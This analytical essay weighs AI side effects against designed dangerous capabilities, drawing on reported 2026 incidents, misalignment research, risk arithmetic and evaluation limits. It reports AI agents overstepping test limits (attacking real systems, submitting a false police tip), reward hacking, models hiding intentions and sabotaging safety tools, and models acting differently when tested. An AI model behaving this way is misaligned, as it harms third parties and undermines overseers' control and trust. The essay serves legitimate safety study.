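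The UK's AI Security Institute found related behaviour in its own tests, where it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder cases. Claude worked around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some run by government agencies. Anthropic said these actions had "minimal real-world impact".

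On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a web form meant for the Philadelphia police. It had been told to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages was about the murder. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

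Anthropic said it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

| Case | What the agents were supposed to do | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Exploit software in a closed test | 8 days from the break-in to OpenAI's alarm |
| Department of Education | Apparently answer a research question | 100 days until Transluce told the department |
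| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Find hidden data in a closed test | About 7 months until Anthropic found the incident |
| False murder tip | Invent and carry out tasks on web pages | 81 days until Anthropic told the police |

### Security lapses or misaligned models?

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) notes that critics of the industry blame many of these incidents on the companies' poor security. Tom's Hardware blamed lax cybersecurity for Anthropic's incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that OpenAI ran its test with "insufficient safeguards". On this view, talk of AI "going rogue" distracts from ordinary negligence, much as Krueger feared the word "accident" would.

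The critics have a strong case against Anthropic, which believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. They are only partly right about OpenAI, because its agents got out through previously unknown flaws that even a careful company couldn't have fixed beforehand. But OpenAI also failed to run its monitors on the test and carried on after several warnings.

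Bad security doesn't explain why the models did harm once they had the chance. In its first report, in July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

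These incidents were therefore cases of misalignment as well as security failures, but they were much less serious than an attempted takeover. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its task or tried to hide what it was doing. OpenAI's agents cooperated and collected access that might be useful later, which is closer to the power-seeking Carlsmith describes, but they seem to have started doing this in order to pass a test.

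### Traits that nobody trained for

Training can make a model reckless without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, and that these had become more common during the run. Anthropic looked for the origin of Claude's biased reasoning and did not find a single cause.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

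The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the result. A plausible explanation is that the first model learned to behave like an assistant that would secretly harm its user.

Later work made the effect look both easier to cause and easier to fix. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the effect. In November 2025 Anthropic showed that learning to cheat during training could also cause it. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes how an experimental model, trained on real programming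 tasks from Claude's development, began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools without being trained to do either. Anthropic had first taught the model about ways to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in normal training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable mostly stopped the wider misbehaviour.

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. The student named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was a misaligned model, the student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of questions, even though they had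 filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model or a closely related one, and a little mathematics explains why. Suppose that both begin with the same weights, and that giving the teacher its trait changes those weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's output for any given input then changes by about *g*·Δ, where *g* measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. A small training step that makes the student copy this output changes the student's weights by η(*g*·Δ)*g*, where η is a small positive number. Multiplying that change by Δ shows whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did:

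η(*g*·Δ)*g* · Δ = η(*g*·Δ)² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so this step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input is only a list of numbers. If the student starts with different weights, its *g* is different and the argument fails. The proof covers one small step, but real training takes many. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect is fragile and that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppresses it.

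Neither kind of experiment explains the incidents of 2026. Most of the misaligned models in these studies only wrote unpleasant answers, and writing that AI should enslave humans is very different from trying to do it. But developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and filtering that output by its content may not remove every trait the new models can pick up from it. A trait like this would matter most in a model that can already break into computers.

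### The school in Minab

People who use AI to help them kill can also hit a target they didn't intend. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause is contested. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know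 what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts could all be true. Software can work correctly on old information and propose the wrong target, and a person can then approve it. To judge how much AI contributed, outsiders would need to know whether it proposed the school as a target and how carefully anyone checked. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one about every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at once, so that figure doesn't show how long each check took.

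Speed would matter even if AI's error rate were no higher than that of human planners. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, an army that strikes 10 targets a day will hit a wrong one about once every 100 days, while an army that strikes 1,000 a day will hit one about once a day.

### How bad and how often

The expected harm from accidents of this kind is roughly

number of uses × chance of an accident per use × harm per accident

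An AI system's capabilities mostly determine how much damage an accident can do. An agent that can only fill in forms can waste a detective's time, but an equally careless agent that can break into well-defended networks, as OpenAI's models did in the Zero Energy test, could do far more damage. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and the 1977 flu differ in the same way, because a germ that spreads between people can kill far from where it escaped.

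The first two numbers depend mostly on where and how people run a system. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into the surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The model was just as capable of hacking in both conditions. A model therefore has no single accident rate, and a rate from a test with the safeguards off may be far too high for ordinary use but accurate for the company's own laboratory.

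A more capable agent can find more ways past its restrictions, so greater capability can raise the chance of an accident as well as the harm it causes. The way a system is deployed can also make a single accident larger, as in a correlated failure, where many copies fail in the same way at once.

Matias and Zhang object to laws, such as New York's RAISE Act, that choose which models to cover based on the computing power and money used to train them. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. For example, an agent with a modest model and access to a hospital's controls may need closer supervision than a more capable one that can only write text. Their criteria are better for predicting how often accidents will happen, but training compute still gives a rough idea of how much damage a model could do, so regulators would do better to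 use both.

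## Is the emphasis on designed capabilities justified?

Companies and legislators have written their rules on AI catastrophe mainly to address weapons, hacking and loss of control. Someone who calls these dangers "overweight" could mean that they are less likely than people assume, that they would do less damage, or that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on one of two risks, with these made-up numbers.

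| | Engineered pandemic | Slightly bad medical advice from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 1 million |
| Expected deaths | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of deaths that $10 million would prevent | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deaths prevented on average | 500 | 1,000 |

The bad advice is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, but the pandemic's expected death toll is five times as high. The foundation still saves more lives by spending the money on the chatbot, because the example assumes that other people have already paid for the most useful work on pandemics. If $10 million could prevent 0.2% of the pandemic deaths instead of 0.1%, the two choices would save the same number of lives. Hardly anyone has a good estimate of that percentage for a real risk, so people tend to argue about probability or severity and then jump to a conclusion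 about where the effort should go.

### Attackers can look for the worst outcome

Suppose a system can fail in 1,000 ways, and only one leads to catastrophe. A random failure is catastrophic 0.1% of the time. An attacker who knows which failure is catastrophic will choose it almost every time, so a single attack is far more dangerous than a single accident.

But accidents are common, and people who want to cause a catastrophe are rare. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent failures finds the catastrophic pathway is

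1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Choosing the right pathway doesn't guarantee success either. If a plot has five steps, each with a 50% chance of working, 32 independent attempts would carry roughly the same chance of catastrophe. On these numbers, attacks are the greater danger only if there is more than about one attempt for every 30 accidents.

But engineers usually put the most protection where a failure would be worst, so real accidents are not random draws. If that protection makes the catastrophic pathway ten times less likely to fail, the chance that at least one of 1,000 accidents triggers it is only about 10%. The same protection may be less effective against an attacker, who can study it in advance.

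The 63% also depends on the failures being independent. A thousand copies of one flawed model might all fail in the same way, so that only one pathway is tried and the chance drops back to 0.1%. That is reassuring if only a rare kind of failure is dangerous, but not if the catastrophe consists of many systems failing at once, as it would with hospitals that share a model.

AI also blurs the contrast between attackers, who search for ways to do harm, and accidents, which involve no search. A news app that maximises reading time searches through millions of combinations of stories and readers. Nobody has asked it to look for harm, but if harmful stories hold people's attention, it will find them about as reliably as someone who wanted to do damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also searching hard, in their case for answers to a test. The argument from search therefore works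 well for comparing an attack with a burst pipe or a software crash, but much less well for comparing it with the side effects of a powerful system that pursues a badly chosen target.

### When correction works

Another argument for the emphasis on designed capabilities is that societies notice side effects and correct them. This prevents lasting damage only if

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm becomes irreversible

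CrowdStrike met this condition for nearly all the computers it crashed. Governments probably met it for most of the ozone layer when they restricted CFCs, but they acted decades too late to meet it for the children whose brains leaded petrol had damaged.

Each death is irreversible, but a catastrophe can still be prevented until the total reaches a million. If a chatbot caused 100,000 deaths a year, there would be ten years to detect and fix the problem. If researchers took six years to detect it and the developer took three more to fix it, they would prevent the catastrophe, but 900,000 people would already have died.

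Growing harm is worse, because most of it comes at the end. Suppose that a side effect kills 1,000 people in its first year and that the number doubles every year as more people use the system. After *n* years, the total is

1,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The total is 127,000 deaths after seven years and 1,023,000 after ten. A society that noticed after seven years would have seen only about an eighth of the ten-year total but would have less than three years left to act.

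In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see reason for optimism about timing because people adopt AI much more slowly than companies invent it, partly because organisations are careful where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool that performed well in its developer's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals, the kind of experience that makes hospitals cautious.

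The example supports the other side just as well. Hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers discovered how poorly it worked, and the researchers could do so only because hospitals record who has sepsis. Hospitals' caution also doesn't protect people who ask a general chatbot for medical advice at home. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots within about three years, without a regulator first deciding whether the advice was good enough.

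The condition also assumes that somebody is still able to respond, which might not be true in gradual disempowerment.

Speed is a good reason to give biological weapons special attention. If cases of a disease double every three days unchecked, 100 cases become more than 100 million in about two months. Governments had most of a century to react to leaded petrol, and could have saved many people by acting at almost any point. With a fast pandemic, much of the useful work has to happen before the release. But this argument applies equally to other fast harms, including unintended ones such as a correlated failure that shuts down essential services in an afternoon.

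### Tests, owners and existing institutions

Developers can test for many designed capabilities. When the AI Security Institute put OpenAI's models on its cyber range, it learned within days what they could do, and it was obvious which company had to add safeguards. Nobody can run a similar test for whether a model will make society more unequal. This difference makes capability tests a sensible use of money, but being able to measure a danger does not make it more likely or more severe.

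Critics can use the same fact to explain how the emphasis arose, since researchers study what they can measure. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes this problem within research on capabilities. Many forecasts of explosive progress depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Most tests of it use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on those. Kapoor and colleagues think there is a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If they are right, the tests that are easiest to score may mislead researchers even about the danger those tests were designed to measure.

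Side effects are harder to measure, but they can still be studied. Budzyń and colleagues looked for deskilling in the records of colonoscopies that Polish clinics were doing anyway. The result was ambiguous, but the study cost very little compared with an eight-week laboratory trial, and it prompted better research. We can learn a lot from a cheap study when little research exists, so the difficulty of measuring side effects does not always make extra work on them less valuable.

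Harms that nobody can measure usually have nobody clearly responsible for them. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by asking who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. If a model can hack, the developer fits all three criteria well. Responsibility for lost jobs or concentrated power might fall to a finance ministry, a competition regulator and several hundred companies, none of which could solve the problem alone. Saeri and colleagues warn that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is spread out like this. Their experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility.

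A diffuse harm can last because each victim loses too little to justify fighting it. If a company's AI system costs each of 100 million people $10, the total loss is $1 billion. No victim will pay a lawyer $1,000 to recover $10, while the company can spend millions defending the $1 billion. Group lawsuits and regulators exist partly to solve this problem, and they sometimes do, but they can't start until somebody has noticed the loss.

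A fourth argument for the emphasis is that labour ministries, environmental agencies, product safety regulators and courts already deal with many side effects, so perhaps people who worry about catastrophe should work on what those institutions neglect. The argument is persuasive for air pollution from data centres, because agencies have measured and limited the same pollutants for decades and a specialist in AI catastrophe would have little to add.

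The argument from existing institutions is much less persuasive for interactions among many AI systems, which no agency is obviously responsible for and which get little coverage in lists of risks or governance documents. It also applies to designed capabilities. Police forces, intelligence services, armies and public health agencies all work to prevent or limit deliberate mass harm, and the NCSC exists to defend Britain from cyberattack. But the existence of an institution doesn't show how much of a problem it can handle. An international treaty has banned bioweapons since 1975, yet they still need extra work. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the body supporting that treaty had an annual budget of about $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

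### Does bad intent make harm look larger?

People might also emphasise deliberate harm because damage seems worse to them when it is intended. The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested this in their 2013 paper *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made it by mistake and others that he had done so on purpose. The loss was the same, but those who thought it was deliberate rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

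That result may have an innocent explanation, since employees might reasonably feel worse about a boss who cheated them. The next experiment used a question with a correct answer. Another 55 people read about a town with a water shortage, watched a list of the damages appear quickly on a screen, and estimated the total.

| What people believed | Average estimate | Difference from the true total of $2,862 |
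|---|---|---|
| A man diverted the river by accident | $2,753 | 4% too low |
| A man diverted the river on purpose | $5,120 | 79% too high |

The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that the exaggeration persisted when people could earn money for accuracy, and even when they could separately say how much the man should pay as punishment. The comparison case it describes was a drought, though, and people may think about natural disasters differently from human mistakes.

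Ames and Fiske found the effect again in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015). They also found that people who had read about a deliberate harm chose to spend time blaming and punishing instead of doing other appealing tasks. This supports their explanation that people exaggerate the damage to build a case against the person responsible. However, the same two psychologists did the earlier work, so this is not an independent replication.

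In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated an older experiment and found a related effect, that people consider an act more moral if the harm is a by-product. FORRT's *The Preference for Indirect Harm*, an entry in a database of replications, puts the difference at a little under half a standard deviation among 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 people online. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, people rated the harm from cultural appropriation at 4.49 on average when the person meant badly and 2.32 when the person meant well. These results fit with Ames and Fiske's, but neither study had a correct answer for the amount of harm, so they can't confirm that people overestimate it.

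The effect could plausibly influence AI research. Experts imagining a future catastrophe have far more freedom to exaggerate than someone adding up a list of prices. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, the gap between dangerous capabilities and centralisation of power is small enough that a bias of this size could explain all of it. But nobody has tested AI researchers for the bias, and it could not explain a tenfold or hundredfold gap. The bias also concerns how bad people think a harm is, so they have less room to exaggerate when a rule or a survey fixes the harm at a million deaths, although the same feelings might affect their probability estimates.

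Reacting more strongly to intent can also make sense. A person who has deliberately poisoned a town's water may do it again, while someone who did it by accident will probably be more careful. That is a good reason to spend more on stopping the deliberate poisoner, but not to overestimate the damage from the first attack. Ames and Fiske worry that governments overestimate the damage from intentional harm, and that they spend too much on terrorism and too little on problems such as malnutrition.

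### Competition can block correction

A company that discovers a side effect may hesitate to fix it if the fix would help its rivals. This weakens the argument that societies will correct the harm, though less so when customers notice the side effect and dislike it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users complained. Competition helped in that case because annoyed users could switch to another company's product.

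Competition seems less likely to fix a fault that customers like. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users gave higher ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that fixed such a fault could lose customers to one that didn't. Competition also doesn't protect people who live near a power station that supplies a chatbot they have never used.

Competition is a reason to worry about designed capabilities as well as side effects, since a developer that delays a model to test its hacking ability also gives its rivals time to catch up. It is a somewhat stronger reason to worry about harm that nobody can trace, mainly because a company might expect a terrible scandal if terrorists killed thousands of people with its model, but might never be blamed for a slow rise in heart disease.

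### Bostrom's vulnerable worlds

Some of the best-known writing on catastrophe includes harm that nobody wanted. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, the world will almost certainly be devastated at some point unless it changes how it governs itself.

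Bostrom argues that governments currently can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things or make countries cooperate, and that people have a very wide range of motives. He calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition" and describes four ways in which it could be fatal.

| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Does anyone aim at the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter | A technology has a hidden danger | No |
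| 1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials | A few people want mass destruction and can cause it | Yes |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first wins | Powerful countries have a reason to attack | Yes |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": the climate is far more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Many people each do a little damage | No |

Type 0 is closest to a pure accident. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a forum post about the paper, explains that Bostrom uses "inadvertent" to mean bad luck, not a failure to cooperate. One of his real examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because a form of lithium that the designers had thought almost inert added to the reaction. Type 2b is also a side effect, even though the people involved may fully understand what they are doing.

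So half of Bostrom's types are side effects, but side effects may not make up half of the danger, since he gives no probability for each type. His threshold is also far higher than the million deaths that count as a catastrophe here. He requires the death of at least 15% of the world's population, which is about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

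Bostrom thinks that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. If that fraction were one in a million, it would include about 8,000 people. Hardly any of them could kill a million people now, so their number makes little difference. If AI brought the means within reach of most of them, as in Type 1, the number of attempts could rise very suddenly, so a short record of failed or small attacks provides only limited reassurance.

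Bostrom's proposed protections show why overemphasising designed capabilities can be dangerous. He argues that stabilising a vulnerable world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Extensive surveillance might stop a Type 1 attacker, but, as Bostrom acknowledges, a government could use the same powers to make itself impossible to remove. If people overestimated the danger from lone attackers, they might accept a permanent dictatorship to prevent an unlikely attack. For Type 2b, surveillance of individuals would matter much less than agreements between countries, like the one that protected the ozone layer.

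### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord went further than Bostrom and put numbers on the chance of an existential catastrophe from various causes over the next 100 years. He defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential.

| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
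| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Climate change and other environmental damage are the clearest side effects in the table, and their combined risk is only 1 in 500. Ord considers engineered pandemics alone about 17 times as likely. A bias towards deliberate harm like the one in Ames and Fiske's experiments could not produce such a large difference by itself.

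Ord considered unforeseen risks as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but they shouldn't be counted as side effects. An unforeseen danger might be a weapon that nobody has thought of yet, and people can foresee a side effect for decades without stopping it. His estimate does show that he expected a list of known threats to miss a lot, which is an argument for general preparation, since nobody can write a capability test for a danger they haven't imagined.

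The figure for AI is simpler than it might appear. According to Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of potential causes of human extinction*, Ord started from a typical expert view that there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than humans this century. Experts working on alignment gave humanity an 80% chance of surviving that change in control of its future, which leaves a 20% chance of failure:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

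Someone who accepts the 20% and now considers such AI almost certain this century would put the risk at 1 in 5. Other estimates are much lower. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but Ord's figure also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

Ord did not intend the numbers to be precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, quotes his warning that they only "show the right order of magnitude". The difference between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 is therefore too small to support much of a conclusion. The table also doesn't show how common smaller catastrophes are. Leaded petrol may have killed tens of millions of people without threatening humanity's long-term future, so a similar disaster in the future would not be included in Ord's estimates.

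A side effect can still add to the risk in the other rows. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview with Ord, discusses what he calls risk factors, which are conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. His best-known example is war between great powers. If mass unemployment made governments so unstable that the chance of an AI takeover rose from 10% to 12%, that increase would be larger than the risk from nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage combined. A list of separate causes would include the whole increase under AI takeover.

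### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to prepare for both kinds of harm. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will be set by people and organisations, which change more slowly than the technology. They want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they don't want safety to depend on keeping them from malicious people.

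Resilience here means a society's ability to absorb damage and recover. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week will cope better with an outage, whether the cause is a Russian hacker, a faulty update or an AI agent that exceeded the scope of a test. Its planners don't have to know which will happen first.

This is mainly an argument about where extra work would do the most good. Suppose the foundation with $10 million could instead pay for more hospital staff, who would treat both victims of the pandemic and patients who came late because a chatbot had reassured them. If that prevented 0.25% of the deaths from each, it would save 1,250 people from the pandemic and 250 from the bad advice. The total, 1,500, is more than either of the foundation's other choices would save, and the foundation would not have to decide which risk was greater. This result depends on the assumed 0.25%,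 and a measure that addresses many risks may reduce each one only slightly.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence, but they don't compare spending on it with spending on anything else, so the claim is their judgement. They were also announcing STABL, a new research organisation that will work on resilience. Governments already pay for a great deal of resilience without calling it that, including hospitals, emergency services and spare power stations. They may not be preparing for the ways AI could make these fail together.

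Their view that institutions change slowly has mixed implications for side effects. If companies take years to reorganise around AI, harm from that change will also build up more slowly, giving people more time to notice it. But regulators and courts are institutions too, and they may be just as slow to respond. Resilience also cannot do much about a loss of influence that is already permanent, because recovery needs people who still have the power to rebuild. Even the hospital that can work on paper has to keep paying for staff it rarely needs, while a rival that dismisses them can charge less.

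## Can tests before release find side effects?

Tests before release can find some side effects, mainly those that a single AI system causes quickly and visibly, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong files. They are much worse at finding harm that takes months to appear, affects only a tiny share of users, or depends on other systems.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat model, such as a criminal group attacking a power company. The developer looks for a step that currently stops most attackers and that AI might make easier, then writes a task that approximates that step. Testers usually switch off the model's safeguards and give it good tools and several attempts to find out the most it can do. If the model's score reaches the developer's threshold, the developer has to add safeguards or delay the release.

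A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy cyber range tests this second ability fairly directly.

Tests before release work well for capabilities because testers can learn a lot from a single success. If a model breaks into a network in one run out of ten, they know it can break into networks. For side effects, testers need to know how often something goes wrong in ordinary use, and the cause may lie outside anything they test. A doctor who read one answer from the slightly too reassuring chatbot might see nothing wrong with it. If doctors lose their skills after months of using colonoscopy software, testing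 the software won't reveal this, because the change is in the doctors. Testing one hospital's system also won't show that nine other hospitals rely on the same model.

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test will show fewer side effects in testing than in real use.

### What 10,000 harmless conversations can show

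Suppose that testers read 10,000 conversations with a new chatbot and find no serious harm. If the true rate of harm is *p* per conversation, the chance of finding none is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−10,000*p*)

If testers run 10,000 conversations and find no case of serious harm, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This is an example of the rule of three, by which the upper limit on the rate after *n* trials without a case is about 3/*n*. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 cases of serious harm in a billion conversations. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the testers would need about three million conversations without a case.

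Testers can learn more from the same amount of work if they know where to look. Suppose a certain kind of harm happens only to people who ask about chest pain, and one conversation in 1,000 is about chest pain. If testers read 10,000 conversations about chest pain and found no harm, the upper limit on its rate would be 300 cases in a billion conversations of all kinds. But they would have to think of chest pain first, and they would have to recognise the harm, since a larger sample doesn't help if they mark harmful answers as good.

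### What existing tests cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks into categories from the EU's Code of Practice. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The table's last column averages the six benchmarks' shares so that the largest benchmark doesn't dominate. One question can count in several rows.

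| What the questions test | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Evading oversight, copying itself or automating AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Collusion or conflict between AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Only 844 questions (0.4%) were related to loss of control. Of these, 813 were about misalignment, and most of those tested whether the model knew ethical theories from philosophy exams.

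This somewhat weakens the complaint that researchers neglect side effects, because hallucination and bias, which dominate these benchmarks, are usually unintended. But the benchmarks test them less thoroughly than one would think from the numbers. More than 80% of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge exam on which any wrong answer can count as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues also left out the confidential evaluations that companies commission from specialists, which include much of the work on dangerous capabilities.

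Public tests for loss of control exist. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks to cover all four risks named in the EU code, including loss of control. However, none of the six benchmarks in the earlier study tests how AI systems affect each other, which matters for correlated failures.

Developers publish little about their models' effects on society. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored each for detail from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because developers scored 0 for every topic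 they left out, while the researchers found outside studies by searching for those topics.

Developers have reported less about environmental impact since late 2023, although their earlier reports show that they can measure it. In one of ten interviews, someone who worked for a developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Reuel and colleagues left out effects such as inequality and the concentration of authority because these depend on how people deploy a model. Even this large study of social impact therefore doesn't cover the slow routes to catastrophe.

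Tests of AI agents have gaps too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks. Most run agents in closed test environments, and they focus more on dangers from outside the agent, such as malicious instructions, than on those that arise within it. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models' safety similarly. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement is reasonable because the benchmarks test different risks, but a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on another.

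### Penalising side effects during training

Between about 2018 and 2020, several researchers tried to make AI agents avoid side effects without listing them in advance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, worked with reinforcement learning and proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent gets a reward for its task, minus a penalty for changing its own ability to achieve other goals:

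penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here *Q*ᵢ(action) is how well the agent could do at goal *i* if it took the action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The sum runs over all the other goals. The agent then tries to maximise

task reward − λ × penalty / scale

where λ sets how cautious it is. The scale is the sum of the *Q* values for doing nothing, which stops the penalty from depending on the units.

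Suppose a factory robot has to fetch a box and a vase is in the way. The designer gives it three other goals, and λ is 1.

| | Do nothing | Drive through the vase | Go round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to keep the vase intact | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ability to keep the floor clean | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Ability to make parts | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Penalty | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reward after penalty | 0 | 1 − 14/30 = 0.53 | 0.9 − 3/30 = 0.80 |

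Without the penalty, the robot would drive through the vase to save time. With it, the robot goes round.

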